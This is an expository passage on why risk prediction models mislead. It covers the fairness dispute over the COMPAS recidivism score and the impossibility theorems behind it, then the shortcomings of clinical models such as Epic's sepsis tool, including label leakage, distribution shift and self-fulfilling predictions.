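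## Conflicting measures of fairness in criminal risk scores

The researchers who found racial bias in the care management score could check it against blood tests. No similar check exists for a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, because nobody has a full record of who does. Developers and critics both rely on arrest records instead, and people who agree on the arrest figures can still disagree about whether a score is fair.

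The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the US company Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017. Defendants answer questions about topics such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. The software produces several scores from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Critics have often described the risk score as a formula with 137 inputs. The company replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of those items record a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. In 2016 it had declined to disclose the exact calculation.

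Judges may see such a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and parole boards may see one when deciding whether to release a prisoner. Judges also use the scores in sentencing. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that Pennsylvania and Virginia had laws permitting this if the sentence stayed within the usual guidelines. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, with restrictions.

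### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people and counted any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of recidivism.

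| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, or one minus sensitivity. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as similar White defendants to have been flagged as high risk, while White defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Longer criminal records explain only part of this. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still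 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups, at 63% and 59%. The criminologist Anthony Flores and two colleagues also showed that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rates of new arrests. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to a defendant whom the software had wrongly classified as a future criminal.

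*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's dataset was 45.1% but should have been 36.2%. ProPublica had kept some recidivists who were screened too recently for a full two years of follow-up, but dropped non-recidivists who were screened just as recently. This mistake inflated the positive predictive values. It hardly affected the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

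### Why the measures conflict

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value at a given threshold is the same for each group. Calibration within groups applies to every score rather than to one threshold. Of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, for example, 30% should have the outcome. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so its defenders relied on a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score have the same rearrest rate in every group. Equal error rates means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups. By race, COMPAS roughly met predictive parity and the weaker version of calibration, but it clearly failed to have equal error rates.

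Chouldechova proved that this combination was no accident. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. There are *pN* recidivists, and a score with sensitivity *s* correctly flags *spN* of them. If the positive predictive value is *PPV*, there are (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of false positives is *spN* × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

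false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × *s*.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (*PPV*) and the same sensitivity (*s*) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives. The table shows this for two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, with both measures at 60% in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
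|---|---|---|
| Recidivists | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

One could equalise the error rates by flagging more people in the second group until its false positive rate also reached 40%. If sensitivity stayed at 60%, 280 flags in that group would be wrong and 180 correct, so a flagged person would have a 39% chance of reoffending, compared with 60% in the first group. One could instead flag fewer people in the first group, but Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black recidivists to bring the Black false positive rate down to the White one while keeping flags equally reliable.

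In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. By the formula, that difference alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black recidivists but only 52% of White recidivists.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that does not depend on a threshold. They require scores to be calibrated within each group. They also require both groups to have the same average score, *x*, among people who have the outcome, and the same average score, *y*, among people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). If the groups have different base rates,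 this equation can hold for both only if *y* and the bracket are zero, which makes *x* equal to 1, so everyone who will reoffend must score 100% and everyone else 0%.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception, and equal base rates are the other. When base rates are equal, a developer can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same uninformative score, the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these exceptions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's intuitive estimates of risk.

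Some fairness measures are compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated within groups and also rank people equally well in each. COMPAS ranked Black and White defendants about equally well, though not very well. Given two defendants, it put them in the right order about 62% of the time in each group, compared with 50% by chance.

### Coins and rooms

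The theorems show that a developer must usually give up one of these conditions, but they don't show which one matters. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires none of them except, perhaps, calibration within groups. He reasons that fairness does not require a criterion if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it, and that one perfectly fair algorithm violates all ten of the other criteria he considers, including equal error rates and predictive parity.

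Hedden supports the second premise with an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to Room A or Room B. An algorithm reports the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

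The base rates are equal, yet the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The algorithm makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. It uses the best possible evidence about each person and ignores which room they are in, so it is hard to see how it could treat anyone unfairly for being in Room B.

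False positive rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police start arresting people from the first group in the worked example for trivial offences, adding 500 people who are not flagged and never reoffend. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) likewise rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

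The first premise is hard to dispute if a criterion must hold in every conceivable case. Most replies instead question how far the coin example applies to race. Hedden concedes that the rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply, written with Eleonora Viganò and others, arguing that morally distinct kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's similar view that past injustice can give people a reason to care about a model's unequal performance, even if that reason would not apply in every possible world.

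This seems the best reply to Hedden. On this view, unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but that has few implications for a courtroom. Hedden's position is compatible with this reply, since he allows that a violated criterion may be evidence of unfairness, for example because the algorithm relies on a proxy for race.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness, arguing that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Hellman prefers to compare false positives with false negatives. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but half the false negative rate for White defendants, so mistakes tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on White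 defendants. Because differences in base rates can also produce this pattern, Hellman treats it as grounds for suspicion rather than as unfairness in itself.

Babic and Johnson King argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2025) that the fairness of using a risk score depends on how much the decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. A judge who would tolerate two wrongful detentions of Black defendants to prevent one crime, but only one wrongful detention of a White defendant, would be unfair whatever the error rates turned out to be. Error rates are still useful evidence of such a preference, since few judges would admit to it.

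Much of the disagreement is about which defendants count as alike. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If the relevant feature is whether someone will reoffend, two people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged as high risk, and unequal false positive rates are unfair. If the relevant feature is the risk that the evidence supports, two people with the same evidence should receive the same score, and their groups' error rates may differ. A court cannot know who will reoffend, which favours the second reading. But detaining someone who would not have reoffended is a serious harm even if the evidence supported it, and the second reading does not account for how such harms are distributed across groups.

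### Whether a score means the same thing for everyone

Hedden's coin example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not show that fairness requires it. The argument for requiring calibration is that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to, so a judge has no reason to read it differently for Black and White defendants. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) argues that calibration cannot guarantee this because every person belongs to many groups.

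ProPublica found that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Initial studies of a different score, which US federal courts use to plan supervision after a conviction, found it calibrated by race but not by sex. If a Black woman and a White man received the same score from such a tool, a judge would conclude that they pose the same risk when comparing them by race, but different risks when comparing them by sex.

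Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the probability assigned to a person depends on which group that person is placed in, and the statistics do not determine which group is right. Checking more groups helps only up to a point, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Hu notes that for any imperfect score, one can define a group consisting of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the score will be miscalibrated for that group.

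Hu is not satisfied with the philosopher Benjamin Eva's version of the answer that courts should check calibration only for socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex, because nobody cares about arbitrary ones. In an example adapted from Eva's, old and young drivers with the same score have the same average risk, but young drivers with good credit are much safer than their score implies. It is little comfort to those drivers that the score is fair to young people in general.

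Hu's argument undermines the claim that calibration protects individuals in a way that error rates cannot, because both are averages over groups that someone has to choose. Calibration is still useful. If a score of 7 corresponded to a 60% rearrest rate for White defendants and 40% for Black defendants, a court would have good reason to stop using the score.

Others have looked for fairness conditions that could hold together. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduces Spanning, a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Beigang suggests comparing pairs of people who match in everything except the protected trait. Critics reply that nobody can isolate race this way, because income, neighbourhood and contact with the police are partly what it means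 to belong to a race in the United States. Neither proposal removes the mathematical conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because the first requires less than calibration and the second compares a different set of people.

### Arrests in place of offences

Every figure in the COMPAS dispute depends on arrests. Chouldechova acknowledges that the data do not record reoffending itself, which is the outcome of interest, and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people whom both ProPublica and Northpointe counted as law-abiding may have committed crimes without being arrested, and some who were arrested again may have committed no crime.

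Undetected crime matters more for comparisons between groups when offenders in one group are more likely to be arrested than offenders in another. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score can be perfectly calibrated to these arrests in both groups and still rate members of group A higher than equally dangerous members of group B. If the chance of getting caught does not vary with risk within a group, a score of 30% corresponds to a 40% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

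The same flaw affects ProPublica's error rates. A flagged person who reoffends without getting caught counts as a false positive. If White reoffenders were more likely to escape arrest, more of the White "false positives" would be correct predictions, and the true gap between the groups' false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported. More accurate data on reoffending could also change the base rates that make the measures conflict. In the hypothetical case, the true base rates are equal, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates comes entirely from differences in policing.

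Courts faced this problem long before they used software. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma cited men's higher arrest rates for drunk driving to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Hellman recalls Justice William Brennan's answer that reckless young men end up in arrest statistics while reckless young women are "chivalrously escorted home".

Hellman reports that some scholars would train risk scores only on arrests for violent crime, where police discretion probably matters less. Northpointe's sample still shows a racial difference under that definition, with 14% of Black defendants and 9% of White defendants having a new arrest for a violent offence. This suggests that uneven policing of minor crime does not fully explain the difference, though it may contribute. Violent crime is also harder to predict because it is rarer. Only about 20% of the people whom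 COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years.

The Broward County records alone cannot show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in policing. Separating the two would require evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys of victims or offenders, which have their own errors.

### Malfunction, value choice or symptom

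A risk score can have unequal false positive rates without malfunctioning. When recorded base rates differ between groups, any imperfect score whose flags are equally reliable for each group will have unequal error rates, so people have no good reason to expect equal ones. Like a petrol car's exhaust, the disparity is a harmful effect that no comparable product avoids. But if a score ranks Black defendants less accurately than White ones, or if a developer could reduce errors for Black defendants without making predictions much worse for anyone else, the gap is larger than it needs to be, and the excess is a defect that somebody could fix. Hellman suggests looking for such improvements by letting a model weigh other facts differently depending on race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black ones.

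How many people the gap harms, and how badly, depends partly on the threshold people choose for flagging someone as high risk. If missing a reoffender is *k* times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, it makes sense to flag anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which imply thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. Someone who thinks it worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one would set the threshold above 50%. A higher threshold does not necessarily bring the groups closer together. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged, up from nearly twice as likely at a lower threshold.

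Another choice is what a flag leads to, which determines whom the same errors disadvantage. If a flag added a year to a sentence, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months longer than White defendants who did not. If it led to a place on a drug treatment programme instead, a false positive would be a benefit, and the White reoffenders whom the score missed would have the complaint.

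The difference in base rates comes from unequal policing, unequal conditions that lead to crime, or both. Adjusting the score cannot remove either cause, although a court may still decide to adjust it, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. Hedden favours acting elsewhere where possible, through criminal justice reform or changes in how courts use the scores, but admits that the people who design a score often have no power to do so. In the case of COMPAS, some gap was mathematically unavoidable once the arrest rates differed, and it led to lost liberty because courts used the score. The arrest records cannot show how much of the gap the police created.

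## Why clinical prediction models fail outside their test conditions

Many hospitals have relied on prediction models that did well in the developer's tests but poorly on their own wards. They did so even though a hospital can usually find out within days whether a patient became seriously ill, which makes its predictions easier to check than a court's risk scores, because courts have no full record of crime to compare them with.

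A test result describes how a model performed on particular patients, with particular equipment and under one definition of the illness. It can be a poor guide to how the model will perform elsewhere if the data there differ from the data it was built on, a problem called distribution shift. The test itself can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome or gives the model information that, in practice, would arrive too late to help anyone.

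Researchers have studied these problems most closely in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Halamka and Cerrato (2022) report in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals have good reason to want early warning of sepsis.

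### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US seller of electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model multiplies values from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

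Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, and it ranked patients about as well as COMPAS ranked defendants.

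The hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, was about 83%. For 1,000 patients, those rates give the following numbers.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
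| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is correct, and two-thirds of the sepsis cases trigger no alert. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2.5%.

Even some of the correct alerts were of little use. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 hospital stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up, which would likely lead staff to ignore its alerts.

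### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, but that its analysis was not wrong. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the Michigan team considered them too imprecise to identify sepsis or when it began.

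No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to identify cases by applying a definition to patient records, and the choice of definition matters a great deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model against three standard definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

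| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of sepsis cases more than doubles from one definition to another. The model also ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though its developers trained it on Sepsis-3. Cases that meet some definitions are evidently easier to detect than others. A buyer therefore cannot compare two products' AUCs without knowing how each company defined sepsis.

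Whether a prediction counts as early also depends on how onset is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues found that, at a threshold balancing missed cases against false alarms, the model typically flagged patients 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. These figures come from different patients, and eight cases are very few, but together they suggest that a model can flag sepsis before its official onset and still be later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment.

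### When the model follows the doctor

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. These orders raise the score of a sepsis prediction model, which then sends an alert to the same doctor. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, a standard test counts the alert as a successful early prediction. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was vulnerable to this problem because its inputs included antibiotics.

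Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. For the last test, they kept only predictions made before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

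| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the period when a warning would be most useful. The model did no better than chance in that period, and 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal definition.

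Leakage explains only part of the decline, because prediction is also harder for any model earlier in a stay, when there is less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data, without any clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off back from the sepsis definition to the first order, its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so leakage may explain less than half of the drop between the last two rows.

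*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Epic's response that hospitals using the model in other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that patients did better with the model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate. For example, if 20 of 100 patients with severe sepsis die and staff start recording 50 mild, nonfatal cases as well, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% with the same number of deaths.

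### Changed patients, equipment and practice

Michigan's results do not apply everywhere. A study of nine hospitals found that the first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A fast pulse and an abnormal blood count are much weaker signs of sepsis in a patient having chemotherapy than in someone with a sprained ankle. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern inside one hospital group with the newer version, whose AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

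Sepsis prediction models can perform poorly in emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

A change of equipment can make a model unreliable even when the patients stay the same. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes a hospital that was introducing a model to warn of deteriorating patients. During the project, the hospital changed the sensitivity of its test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so the model's input no longer had the scale its developers had assumed. The resulting errors may go unnoticed because the new numbers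 can still look plausible.

Clinical data also reflect clinicians' habits. If doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, the order itself helps to predict sepsis. If the hospital then starts testing nearly everyone who arrives with a fever, the order becomes much less informative, but a model with fixed weights will still give it the same weight. US hospitals have had an incentive to make such changes since October 2015, when the SEP-1 quality measure, which rewards early testing and treatment, took effect. Epic developed its model almost entirely on data from before then.

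Working conditions in a clinic can limit a model that reads images well. Google had developed a system that detected diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, in photographs with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Emma Beede and colleagues observed its use in eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses often had to photograph patients in rooms they could not darken, and about a fifth of the images failed the system's quality check.

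The clinics' protocol was to refer patients whose photographs failed the quality check to a specialist, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some patients had to miss a day's work to travel there. Slow internet connections also held up the queue while images uploaded. The quality check was sensible because the model would make more mistakes on blurred photographs. But the published accuracy applied only to images good enough to grade, so the clinics couldn't use it to predict how many of their own images would pass.

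### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records, which addresses some of the differences between hospitals' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained the new one.

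The new version was better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. The new version also remained useful before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 and a typical warning of 1.4 to 7.1 hours for the cases it caught.

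The four systems needed very different thresholds to catch that 60%, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts, so each hospital needs to test the model locally. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition in their first hour, before they had a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the results do not cover some of the fastest cases.

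The alerts may also have affected the count of sepsis cases. Under Sepsis-3, an order for a culture together with antibiotics is evidence of infection. If a doctor orders both because of an alert, the order can help produce the diagnosis that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues saw no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, without showing its scores to clinicians. They report no significant loss of performance for predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, which would mean the leakage had largely gone. Their results support this for blood cultures and antibiotics. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. This comparison matters most because lactate was the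 most common first order in the earlier Michigan data. The drop suggests that the new model still benefits from clinicians' suspicions or from the extra data that follows them.

The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, testing the new model without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The usual method counts patients, using one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score at any time. If a patient's score spikes on Monday and again on Thursday, and sepsis begins on Thursday night, this method records one success and omits Monday's false alarm, even though a nurse would have had to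 deal with both alerts.

That method gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested each hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Simulating an eight-hour mute cut the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

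Local retraining appears to help, since Dutta and colleagues' retrained copy had an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, though they calculated the AUC differently. Wong and colleagues found that, even with retraining, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. None of the three studies tested whether the new model helped patients survive.

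Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first.

### Accurate predictions that mislead

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a failure that better data and a better definition would not have prevented. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

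A model can predict death rates accurately under current care and still be dangerous as a guide to changing that care. Suppose 15% of asthmatic patients would die on an ordinary ward but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die on the ward. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others, and a model that predicts 5% for asthmatic patients is accurate. If a hospital sent them home because of this prediction, they would lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care.

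The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because this model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody could see.

The pneumonia model would at least have started to look wrong once asthmatic patients began dying at home. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a worse possibility, in which a model harms patients and its measured performance improves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing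 tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

The figures below are invented, and assume that radiotherapy does not affect survival for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Alive at six months when the model decides | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

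Twenty more patients die within six months and nobody lives longer, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Checking calibration would reveal the problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But retraining on the new data would make matters worse by lowering the forecast for these patients to 20%. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, using the example of a machine that does the work of failing lungs. Their hypothetical model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, just below the hospital's cut-off of 10%. The hospital stops giving these patients the machine, they die, and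 the retrained model puts their chance of survival at zero.

A model can also be poorly calibrated because it helped patients. If it predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it has not changed anyone's outcome, so it was useless for treatment decisions. They also show that a change in AUC can reveal whether a model did harm, but only if the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients has not changed. Few hospitals meet the first condition. In most cases, interpreting accuracy figures also requires evidence of how the treatment affects each kind of patient.

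### Better outcomes with TREWS

The most encouraging evidence for sepsis alerts comes from a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) reported in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* that the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Their analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving any antibiotics, which excludes alerts that came after doctors had already started treatment.

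Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of about 19%. The first group also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

The TREWS study provides evidence about deaths, which the studies of Epic's second model do not. Its results are consistent with early warnings helping when somebody acts on them. But both groups had TREWS, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the system. A ward with enough staff to answer an alert quickly probably does other things quickly too. Clinicians may also have been slow to confirm sepsis in patients with unusual symptoms, who might have fared worse no matter how early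 the alert came. The study's adjustment could remove these differences only to the extent that the records captured them. Some of the bias could instead make quick responses look less helpful, if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death.

The study therefore cannot show how many of the patients who survived would have died without TREWS. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some hospitals or units to use the system and others to go without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this design for prediction models in general.

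## Why language models produce false statements

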